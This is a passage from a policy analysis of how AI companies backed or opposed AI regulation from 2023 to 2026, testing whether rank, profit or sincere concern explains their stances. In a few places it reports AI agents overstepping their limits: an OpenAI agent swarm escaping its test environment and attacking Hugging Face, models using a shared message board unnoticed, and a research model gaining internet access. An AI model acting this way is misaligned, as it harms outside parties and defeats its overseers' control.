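| CFC limits, 1974 to 1985 | DuPont opposed | Probably DuPont, which opposed |
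| CFC limits and phase-out, 1986 to 1988 | DuPont supported | Probably DuPont, which supported |
| Fuel economy, 1980s | GM opposed | Among the big three, Chrysler, which supported |
| Tobacco law, 2009 | Philip Morris supported | Probably Philip Morris, which supported |
| HFC limits | Unclear | Chemours and Honeywell, which supported |
| GDPR | Google and Facebook sought a weaker law | Unclear |

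A company's size is a poor predictor of whether it will support regulation. DuPont was the largest CFC producer both when it fought limits and when it supported them, and GM opposed a standard that a much smaller competitor defended. Size mattered most in tobacco, where limits on marketing directly protected existing market shares.

A technical lead helped when companies needed a new invention to comply, as with CFCs and HFCs. It mattered much less for fuel economy, because Chrysler complied largely by selling smaller cars.

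Readiness to comply best explains which firms backed the rules, as Kennard's model would predict. But DuPont's early resistance shows that readiness is not enough. Until 1986 the company had little reason to expect a strict worldwide rule, so its head start in substitutes gave it little advantage. It is also easy to call a firm "ready" after it has supported a rule. The fuel economy example is the most convincing because each company's average fuel economy was public before the court case. Philip Morris is a weaker example because its readiness is hard to separate from its size.

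These cases are also well known because historians are drawn to a large company that asks for a ban on its own product, and not to a well-prepared company that says nothing. The cases therefore show that commercial interest can lead companies to support regulation, but not how often it does. In Kennard's much larger sample, even firms whose competitors faced high costs rarely lobbied for the climate bill.

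Most of these rules also restricted products, not research. DuPont could give up CFCs because it expected to invent and sell something better, and the treaty rewarded it for doing so quickly. A safety standard for AI could similarly reward labs that develop better safeguards. A freeze or a speed limit would restrict the research itself, so a lab could not make up for lost sales by inventing the next product sooner.

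## What AI companies supported and opposed, 2023 to 2026

AI companies have taken sides on more than a dozen bills, letters and proposals since 2023. Their positions only partly fit what we would expect if a company's place in the race determined its view of regulation. In that case, leaders would have backed AI rules and laggards would have opposed them. A ceiling would reverse this pattern if companies considered only profit, because it stops only the leader.

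### Early proposals, 2023 to 2025

Musk signed the open letter of March 2023 about two weeks after registering a company called X.AI, which had no model yet. The letter called for a pause on training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, which would have left his new lab free to catch up with OpenAI. Altman did not sign, and later complained that the letter lacked technical nuance.

Amodei did not sign either, although Anthropic was behind OpenAI and would have gained commercially from a ceiling. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he explains that a pause "made little sense back then" because the models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

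In May 2023, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told the US Senate that a new federal agency should license AI systems above a certain capability. That month, OpenAI also suggested that labs could agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year. A leader that cared only about profit should want both a safety standard and a speed limit. Google, whose models then trailed GPT-4, told the Commerce Department in June that it preferred to spread oversight across existing agencies.

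The pattern did not hold in 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with penalties. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down, and it would have let the state sue them over serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic won some amendments and then wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Musk backed it, though xAI was still behind its competitors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

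OpenAI was a leader both when it called for licensing and when it opposed SB 1047, which required no licence. It argued that rules like those in the bill should come from the federal government.

In July 2025, the European Union published a code of practice, a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with its AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI, whose Grok 4 had just taken first place on Artificial Analysis's index, signed only the chapter on safety and security. Amazon and the French lab Mistral, both laggards, signed the whole code.

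That September, California adopted SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it, while Meta and OpenAI lobbied against it. OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead, which is consistent with preferring one uniform rule to a patchwork.

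### The review order that Trump shelved

In May 2026, President Trump was due to sign an executive order on testing advanced models. The order would have let companies choose to submit a model to national security agencies up to 90 days before its release. Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the order. These two companies also had the strongest models for hacking. Anthropic had restricted who could use its Mythos model for that reason, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable.

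Trump called off the signing on 21 May, hours before the ceremony. Semafor, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Musk, Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former Trump AI adviser, persuaded the White House to drop the order. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that all three spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, but one of its sources said the main reason was Trump's own dislike of regulation. Trump said he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead over China.

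Musk denied the story, writing on X that he still didn't know what was in the order and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. The evidence about Zuckerberg is stronger, because several outlets reported his part and he doesn't appear to have denied it. But those outlets all relied on unnamed sources and may have spoken to the same people.

Sacks reportedly feared that the voluntary review would work like a licence and slow down releases, and that a later administration could make it compulsory. In June, Trump signed a milder order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*.

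The difference between 90 days and 30 is large compared with the gaps between competitors. If American labs had released every closed model 90 days later and Moonshot had kept to its schedule, Raschka's 93-day gap between the best open-weight and closed models would have shrunk to three days. A 30-day delay would have left a gap of about two months. The real effect would be smaller, because labs could prepare a launch during the review and Moonshot would have had less to copy in the meantime.

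### Three plans for a regulator

By mid-July, the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had each published a plan for outside oversight. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body funded by the industry and supervised by the federal government. Axios compared it to FINRA, the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves. The proposed body's reviews would be voluntary at first but could later become a condition of selling a model.

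Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a model's release from the first day, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Altman proposed a US-led international forum that would certify companies and countries. Those that met its standards would get access to frontier models and markets.

Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised Hassabis's plan, and Anthropic's Jack Clark called it "excellent". These supporters included both leaders and laggards, and Google itself was behind at the time.

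Axios pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had the lawyers, security teams and technical staff to get through certification, while start-ups would struggle. This advantage would give Google a commercial reason to propose the plan even when its models were behind. The Trump administration drafted an order to create a similar self-regulatory body, but the draft stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

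### Two letters and Zuckerberg's essay

On 24 July, Huang argued that open-weight models give American developers and cybersecurity defenders more tools. He gathered support for a letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", which Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI signed, even though OpenAI sells closed models. Axios did not name Anthropic among the signatories.

Three days later, Amodei called for mandatory testing and tighter chip controls. He also wanted limits on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), but he did not ask for a ban on open-weight models.

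Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier", the employees' letter of 28 July (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They signed as individuals, so the letter is poor evidence of what their companies wanted. Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the letter. He wanted the government, not any one company, to control the tools for slowing development.

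Zuckerberg published an essay the same day, according to Axios. He argued that spreading powerful AI widely would protect people from a few companies and governments controlling it. He also warned that labs copy each other's breakthroughs within months, so a policy that delayed American releases "even by a month" could let foreign models race ahead. Open Magazine's *Zuckerberg Warns China Could Overtake US in AI Race, Urges Faster Buildout* reports that he accepted some oversight. Meta's independent board would approve safety criteria for advanced models, and the company might let the government examine models partway through training.

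The June order and Hassabis's plan would each hold a model back for a month, so Zuckerberg's objection applied to even the mildest reviews on offer. But he supported export controls on chips, as Amodei did. A leader and a laggard could easily agree on that policy because it slowed Chinese labs but not their own companies.

### Amodei's September call

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development (recursive self-improvement), and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

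Amodei's plan had three steps. Each lab would first give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law got in the way. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step whatever its rivals did.

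Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". This fits the earlier worked example, in which a speed limit favours the leader. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when he made the proposal.

The proposal also limited any slowdown to the democracies' lead over China. Amodei warned that if they slowed down by more than that, Chinese projects would pull ahead. He and Zuckerberg both measured delay against that lead, but Amodei was willing to give up much more of it.

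Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Altman agreed at lunchtime, and Hassabis said that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Parekh's *AI* (2026) also names Nadella as a supporter. Berkowitz wrote that Musk had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, but Musk had signed the 2023 letter.

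Agreeing with the essay cost these companies little. It named no speed, and nobody had yet settled what "slow" meant.

### Why Zuckerberg and Huang refused

Zuckerberg replied on 15 September that market forces already make labs careful. "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them," he wrote, in a post quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that he also said labs face "significant liability" for harm and that each can set its own safe pace. He cited Meta's Muse agent, which the company had held back for several months without asking rivals to do the same.

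Zuckerberg repeated the argument to NBC News later that month. He said that labs that find problems should take the time they need, and that "industrywide coordination" was unnecessary, according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

The argument from customers is persuasive when customers themselves suffer the harm, but less so when the victims are outsiders, as Hugging Face was. Liability can cover outsiders, but only up to what a company can pay. If a company worth $100 billion caused $500 billion of damage, $400 billion would go uncompensated, and the company would have too little reason to prevent a disaster that large. Amodei thinks existing liability should stay but is not enough by itself (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

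The delay to Muse shows that a lab will hold back a product to protect its own users and reputation. It is weaker evidence about whether a lab would hold back research while its rivals carried on, which is the problem Amodei wanted to solve.

Zuckerberg also urged labs to devote most of their computing power to serving people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement. In Gan's model of three racing labs, a lab slows down by moving computing power from capability research to serving customers. Zuckerberg and Amodei were therefore closer on the desirable pace than their dispute suggests, but they disagreed about whether each lab would choose it on its own.

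Huang, who spoke at the same conference as Amodei that day, called the choice between speed and safety a false one. He thought companies could solve safety problems themselves, without new laws or a joint slowdown.

His position makes commercial sense for a supplier. A rule that slowed every lab's training could reduce demand for chips, whichever lab led. Nvidia would not necessarily lose sales, because labs might use the spare chips to serve customers instead. But it would still bear some of the risk, without the benefit that a leading lab could expect from having its lead protected.

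### The White House Accord

Two weeks later, the two sides signed the same document. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September, carries the signatures of executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. It asks companies that train frontier models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

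- The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. These safety measures are voluntary, though the Accord acknowledges that governments might one day turn them into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty and does not set a pace for AI development.

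Zuckerberg was the main architect of the Trump AI accord. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, traces the idea to a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner. He then circulated a draft, and Huang helped win support for it. The text has no penalties or timetable.

Both men had a commercial reason to want a mild agreement that might prevent a strict law. Members of Congress were pressing for action on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was campaigning for a pause. Amodei signed the Accord too, but stressed that it was only "a start". Zuckerberg also called it "a start", though he had rejected the slowdown that Amodei wanted next.

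Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to it. Nadella had already praised Hassabis's stricter plan, so Microsoft's not signing is only weak evidence that it opposed safety standards.

### Amodei's proposed law

On 30 November, Amodei turned his September plan into an outline for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, again rejects a general pause as both infeasible and undesirable. Parekh summarises the five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

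- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed testers would examine models and could block both their release and further training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the labs.
- A lab would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
- Models above certain capability thresholds could not go ahead without matching gains in safety and security.

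Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic adopted 14 days for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. A year earlier, OpenAI had taken nearly the opposite position, asking California to accept compliance with other governments' rules as enough.

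The wait would delay a lab by much less than the length of the wait, because the lab could keep using its older model. Suppose the older model lets a lab work at 1.8 times its unaided speed and the new one would raise this to 2. In a 90-day wait, the lab would do 162 days' worth of unaided work instead of 180. It could make up the difference in nine days with the new model, so the rule would delay it by only nine days.

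If the new model instead doubled the lab's speed from 2 to 4, the same wait would set the lab back 45 days. The rule would therefore have the most effect when AI was speeding up its own development fastest, which is the situation Amodei fears. Under the same assumptions, Anthropic's 14-day wait would set it back about 1.5 to 7 days.

The effect on Anthropic's lead depends on which other labs would have to wait. If its closest rivals waited equally long, the gaps between them would hardly change. A lab too far behind for the law to cover it would lose nothing and could gain on all of them. In that respect the proposal resembles a ceiling, which a leader should oppose if it considers only profit.

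The capability thresholds also set a limit, but any lab with good enough safeguards can go past it. If Anthropic expected to meet the conditions before its rivals, it could benefit from them.

### How well rank predicts a company's position

A company counts as a leader in the table if its models were among the best at the time, or close to it. The table shows whether each case fits the simple prediction that leaders support rules and laggards oppose them.

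| Episode | Kind of rule | Leaders | Laggards and suppliers | Did rank predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Ceiling | OpenAI did not sign | Musk signed; Anthropic did not | Only for Anthropic |
| Licensing proposal, May 2023 | Safety standard | OpenAI proposed it | Google preferred existing agencies | Yes |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Binding safety standard | OpenAI and Google opposed; Anthropic cautiously favoured | Meta opposed; Musk supported | Only for Anthropic and Meta |
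| EU code, July 2025 | Voluntary safety standard | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed; xAI signed one chapter | Meta refused; Amazon and Mistral signed | Mostly |
| SB 53, September 2025 | Binding safety standard | Anthropic supported; OpenAI opposed | Meta opposed | Not for OpenAI |
| Shelved order, May 2026 | Voluntary safety standard | Anthropic and OpenAI supported | Meta and xAI reportedly opposed; Musk denies it | Yes, if the reports are right |
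| Hassabis's plan, July 2026 | Safety standard and emergency slowdown | Anthropic and OpenAI praised it | Google proposed it; xAI and Microsoft praised it | Only for Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Open-weights letter, July 2026 | None | OpenAI signed | Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia signed | Not scored |
| Pacing letter, July 2026 | Tools for a speed limit | Senior staff signed | Senior staff signed | Not scored |
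| Zuckerberg's essay, July 2026 | Any rule that delays releases | None | Meta opposed | Yes, for one company |
| Amodei's call, September 2026 | Speed limit and safety standard | Anthropic and OpenAI supported | Google, xAI and Microsoft supported; Meta and Nvidia refused | Not for Google or xAI |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Voluntary safety standard | Anthropic and OpenAI signed | Google, xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed; Amazon and Microsoft did not | No |
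| Amodei's principles, November 2026 | Speed limit, conditional ceiling and safety standard | Anthropic proposed them | None | Yes, for one company |

Rank correctly predicts every racer's position in four of the eleven scored episodes, and two of those four involve only one company. Profit alone does better on the 2023 letter, since it explains why Musk signed and OpenAI didn't, but it wrongly predicts Anthropic's position.

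September 2026 is the hardest case to score. Google was outside the top three when Hassabis endorsed Amodei's call, but it returned to the top three 18 days later. The table lists both xAI and Meta as laggards, though each had come close to the leaders in the previous weeks. The two companies were also close to each other, yet they took opposite sides.

Rank can explain both only if Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 is excluded for having been limited to partners. Such fine distinctions are unreliable anyway. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

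Meta fits the prediction best. It opposed nearly everything except the Accord, which Zuckerberg largely wrote. Anthropic has been near the front since 2024 and has supported nearly every rule. But neither company's rank changed much in that time, so their records don't separate the effect of rank from that of lasting differences between them, such as sources of income or founders' beliefs.

Companies that changed rank or policy stance are a better test of the prediction, and their records don't support it. Google opposed SB 1047 as a leader and proposed a standards body after falling behind. Anthropic was already calling for regulation in 2023, when it trailed OpenAI. OpenAI stayed near the front throughout, but went from opposing California's bills to promoting state regulation in 2026, according to Semafor. Musk supported SB 1047 and Hassabis's plan while xAI was behind, but reportedly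 opposed the May order when xAI's rank was similar.

### Open weights, chip sales and binding rules

Another possible explanation is that companies with an open-weight business oppose regulation. A lab that publishes its model's weights can't monitor or withdraw the model afterwards, so it would find many safety standards hard to meet. This fits Meta, which opposed SB 1047 when its Llama models were open. But Mistral also publishes weights and signed the EU code. OpenAI and Google signed Huang's letter in July and supported pacing in September. Meta refused to slow down even though its best model was not open to the public. Having an open-weight business seems to predict a company's views on openness better than its views on speed.

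Dependence on chip sales explains Nvidia's refusal, but selling to AI developers does not by itself make a company oppose a slowdown. Microsoft and Google also sell computing power to other AI developers, and Nadella and Hassabis both endorsed Amodei's call. Their companies have other large businesses, so they may have less to lose from slower demand for computing.

How binding a rule is predicts the companies' positions better than either of these. Six companies signed the Accord, which has no penalties. The heads of four leading AI developers supported Amodei's September essay, which committed them to nothing specific. Anthropic supported and OpenAI opposed SB 53, which imposed legal duties but gave no power to stop a model. Only Anthropic and Musk favoured SB 1047, under which companies could be sued, and Anthropic did so cautiously.

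This also helps explain why OpenAI asked for licences in principle and then fought an actual bill. Musk is the main exception, since he backed SB 1047 but reportedly opposed a voluntary review. Zuckerberg reportedly opposed the same review, which is easier to explain if he shared Sacks's fear that it would become compulsory.

Amodei's proposed law would be a harder test of support than his September essay because it includes a waiting period of a stated length and a power to block training. Altman, Hassabis and Musk gave their endorsements before he had proposed either.

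## Self-interest or sincere concern: how to tell

Anthropic has supported nearly every AI rule since 2024 and Meta has opposed nearly every one, but their positions alone don't show why. Anthropic's critics suspect it of protecting its lead, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he fears what the industry is building. One could equally suspect Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, of playing down the danger because his company is behind.

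### The argument for regulatory capture

Critics who accuse a leader of supporting a slowdown out of self-interest are claiming that the slowdown would protect the leader's position, that the leader knows this, and that the leader supports the slowdown for that reason.

Smaller firms worry most about the first part. Allyn (2026) reports in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* that critics fear a slowdown would consolidate the frontier labs' power just as many others are trying to catch up. Karpf adds that Amodei wants the government to require the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, which would leave its rivals with more to change.

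But whether a slowdown would hurt smaller firms depends largely on which models the rule covers. A rule that covered only the largest labs would let everyone else keep advancing, and Amodei's proposed law applies only to companies at or near the frontier.

Amodei clearly understands the commercial side. He wrote in September that labs could pace themselves together without giving up their commercial advantage. In his November essay, he describes how Anthropic's safety practices attract staff. When a recruit joins because of one of these practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, so that those companies will copy it. A reputation for safety may attract investors too. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

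A chief executive can know that a rule would be profitable and want it for another reason. Even one who cared only about safety would work out how the rule would affect revenue, and would mention any advantage to reassure investors.

The third part is the hardest to prove. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* calls the idea that big labs want to keep others out "a charge, not a proven motive". The closest thing to internal evidence, an Anthropic draft bill that leaked in October, suggests fear of the government more than a wish to hold back rivals.

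Some critics think the leaders' motives matter less than their influence. From the right, *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (Carney, 2026) argues that big companies don't need to capture rules they created. From the left, *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) supports regulation but opposes leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Both objections apply even if the leaders are sincere, because well-meaning people can still write rules that suit them.

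### What policy experts feared

Even if all three parts are true, the rule is a case of capture only if it also harms the public. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture broadly, to include companies lobbying to weaken rules as well as using strict rules to keep out competitors.

In early 2024, Wei conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Most of the experts feared that companies would secure weak rules or none at all.

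Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them were doubtful. One said that AI developers weren't trying to protect their products with regulatory barriers because they had yet to turn those products into successful businesses. The other thought that regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. The first reason is now out of date, because Anthropic had reported two profitable quarters in a row by September 2026, as Karpf notes.

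The experts worried more about subtler kinds of influence than about donations, which four considered important. In 15 of the 17 interviews, they described companies steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss. They mentioned direct lobbying in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information about AI systems in nine. Some thought companies' voluntary safety policies, including Anthropic's, were setting the agenda for later regulation.

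A company that asks for rules might sincerely want to protect the public, or it might see a political advantage in asking while its competitors are behaving badly. It might also want to turn its existing practices into law, which would force competitors to spend money catching up but require nothing new of the company itself.

Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured US policy. They named 14 goals for AI regulation, so two people could agree on every effect of a rule and still disagree about whether it was capture. A small set of interviews from 2024 can't show how common each motive is today, but it does suggest that looking for capture only among companies that ask for strict rules would miss what most of these experts feared.

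### The argument for sincere concern

According to this explanation, people at the leading labs support the rule because they believe AI is dangerous and expect the rule to reduce the danger.

The obvious objection to the first part is that the AI companies keep building AI. "It is their company. They could just stop," former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky wrote about the July letter from AI employees, as quoted by The Next Web. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, made a similar point after Amodei's September essay, asking why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks wanted the labs to ask for nothing in return and preferred product liability to a system of government approval.

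Sacks has a point. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone still achieves about a quarter of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to every lab, so a lab that was frightened enough should be willing to slow down alone.

The labs' defenders reply that a careful lab that dropped out would only make way for a less careful one. Roger Dearnaley gave an example in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Suppose there is a 20% chance of disaster if the careful lab builds very powerful AI first and a 40% chance if anyone else does. If the careful lab has a one-in-three chance of coming first, the overall risk is about 33%. If it drops out, the risk rises to 40%.

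Gan's model leaves this effect out because its labs are equally careful. But the defence is also convenient, since any lab can use it. If three labs each believe they are the most careful, at least two are wrong.

Amodei argues that a leading company can do more to move others towards better safety practices, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz, who supports pacing, considers this a poor trade-off because it encourages other labs to race and because he finds even Anthropic's safety practices inadequate.

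People who are equally worried disagree about which rules would help. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, criticises Amodei for seeming to think that the United States could do it alone. If Lifland is right, Amodei's proposals are too weak, but that could be a mistake rather than bad faith.

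Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but says it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". His evidence is that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a harsher attack the day before the share sale. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. More than a thousand people signed it within a week.

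Some signatories, including Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who now runs another AI company, lead other technology companies. They may have commercial reasons to attack Anthropic. But commercial reasons don't explain the signatures of Judea Pearl, who won computing's Turing Award, or the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow.

The signatories also disagree about how dangerous AI is. They include Nate Soares, who runs an institute that warns of human extinction, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to advance faster. The statement is therefore an objection to Anthropic's conduct and does not support the idea that the company invented the danger. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) itself treats the attempt to build self-improving AI as reckless.

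### The same suspicion applied to laggards

Self-interest could just as easily shape a laggard's optimism. Meta would probably fall further behind if AI development were slowed. Zuckerberg presumably knows that, and it could be why he calls the danger exaggerated. According to Semafor, he told The Wall Street Journal in July that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions" and expressed surprise at how much of the discussion was about doom.

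The evidence for the first two parts is about as good as the evidence against Anthropic, and the third part is just as hard to prove. His support for chip export controls proves little, since the controls don't slow Meta, but his warning about concentrated control of AI is plausible whatever his motives.

Accusing a rival of regulatory capture can also be self-serving, which is why Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some companies' accusations. Venture capitalists and open-weight developers who warn about entrenched leaders may be right, but they would gain from weaker rules, just as Anthropic might gain from stricter ones.

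### Why support alone proves little

When a rule would both raise a leader's profit and reduce the danger, a worried leader and a self-interested one would both support it, perhaps in the same words.

Suppose an observer thinks a leader is equally likely to be worried or calculating. If both types would endorse a profitable rule 90% of the time, an endorsement doesn't change those odds.

A leader's response to a rule that would reduce its profits is more revealing. If a worried leader would accept such a rule 60% of the time and a calculating leader 10% of the time, acceptance raises the probability that the leader is worried from 50% to about 86%. A refusal lowers it to about 31%. These percentages are only illustrative, but they show why the useful evidence comes from cases where safety and profit conflict.

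### Early warnings and convenient beliefs

Leaders and laggards could also disagree for reasons other than self-interest, because leaders may see dangerous capabilities and incidents first. After an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face in July, Altman called it "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally", Semafor reported. Anthropic cited its own research on AI that speeds up AI development when it endorsed the July letter, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

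This explains why leaders might worry earlier, but probably only by a few months, because the best open-weight models are about three months behind and major incidents soon become public. A lab at the frontier may also fail to notice the danger. Mowshowitz reports in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI trained models for months while the models had access to a shared message board, and discovered this only after the Hugging Face attack. Meta had come close to the frontier by September, but Zuckerberg still rejected a slowdown.

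People also tend to believe what suits them. A leader who would gain from caution may find the evidence of danger more convincing than a laggard who needs to keep developing the technology. Both would then be sincere, without noticing that their position in the race had affected their judgment.

Hiring can produce the same pattern without changing anyone's mind. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of its responsible practices, so the company probably employs unusually worried people. An expert Wei interviewed said research funding can work similarly, with companies supporting academics who already agree with them instead of paying others to change their views.

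### Five tests and what they could show

Five questions can help separate these explanations. The table shows what we would expect, under each explanation, from a leader that supports a slowdown.

| Question | If the leader is calculating | If the leader is worried | If its beliefs follow its interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the concern come before the lead? | Probably not | Possibly | Probably not |
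| Did the firm bear a cost? | Only for a larger gain | Yes, if it reduces the risk | Usually a small one |
| Does the proposed rule bind its author most? | No | Sometimes | Seldom |
| Do people in the firm disagree? | Rarely in public | Often | Less often, since they share interests |
| Do views change when rank changes? | Quickly | No | Gradually |

### Did the concern come before the lead?

Amodei's concern about AI's risks is older than Anthropic. He writes that he was working on them by 2016, and his essay links to a research paper from that year, which supports his account. Anthropic was also calling for regulation in 2023, when it trailed OpenAI.

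This makes it unlikely that Amodei invented his concern to protect a lead, but the concern could still be useful to him now that he has one. A company can also choose safety as its brand before it succeeds, and Anthropic always had a commercial reason to distinguish itself from OpenAI.

The test is less informative about the other companies. OpenAI was already ahead when Altman asked for licensing in 2023, so either self-interest or sincere concern could explain his request. Google had no lead to protect when Hassabis proposed a standards body.

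### Did the firm bear a cost?

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

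The AI Futures Project's model suggests a much smaller effect on the danger, with the delay postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so much of the progress toward the next model does too.

Lifland expects more from Anthropic's experiment of waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, because the delays add up over successive models.

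| Measure | What it would postpone | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept throughout the takeoff period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait, kept throughout the takeoff period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027, as Amodei proposes for a law | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
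| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027, as Amodei proposes for a law | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates depend on a model of how AI speeds up research, and their ranges are wide. They also measure the benefit to the public, not what Anthropic gives up. If Anthropic has a three-month lead and its next model goes on sale six weeks late, it loses nearly half of its lead in the market. If the delay sets its research back by only two or three days, it loses about 3% of its lead in capability. Anthropic could therefore take a real commercial loss while delaying the danger very little.

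Better security would also benefit Anthropic by protecting its model weights from thieves, including competitors, so even a purely commercial company might delay a model to improve it. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway, as part of its normal cycle. Another replied that a fake delay would be risky because an employee would probably expose it. The delay is modest evidence of sincerity, and it would be stronger if outside evaluators confirmed what Anthropic had planned to do otherwise.

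OpenAI has paused training more than once. Semafor reported that the company stopped training the model behind the Hugging Face attack. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, according to Axios. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes another pause, from 20 September to 1 October, when the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

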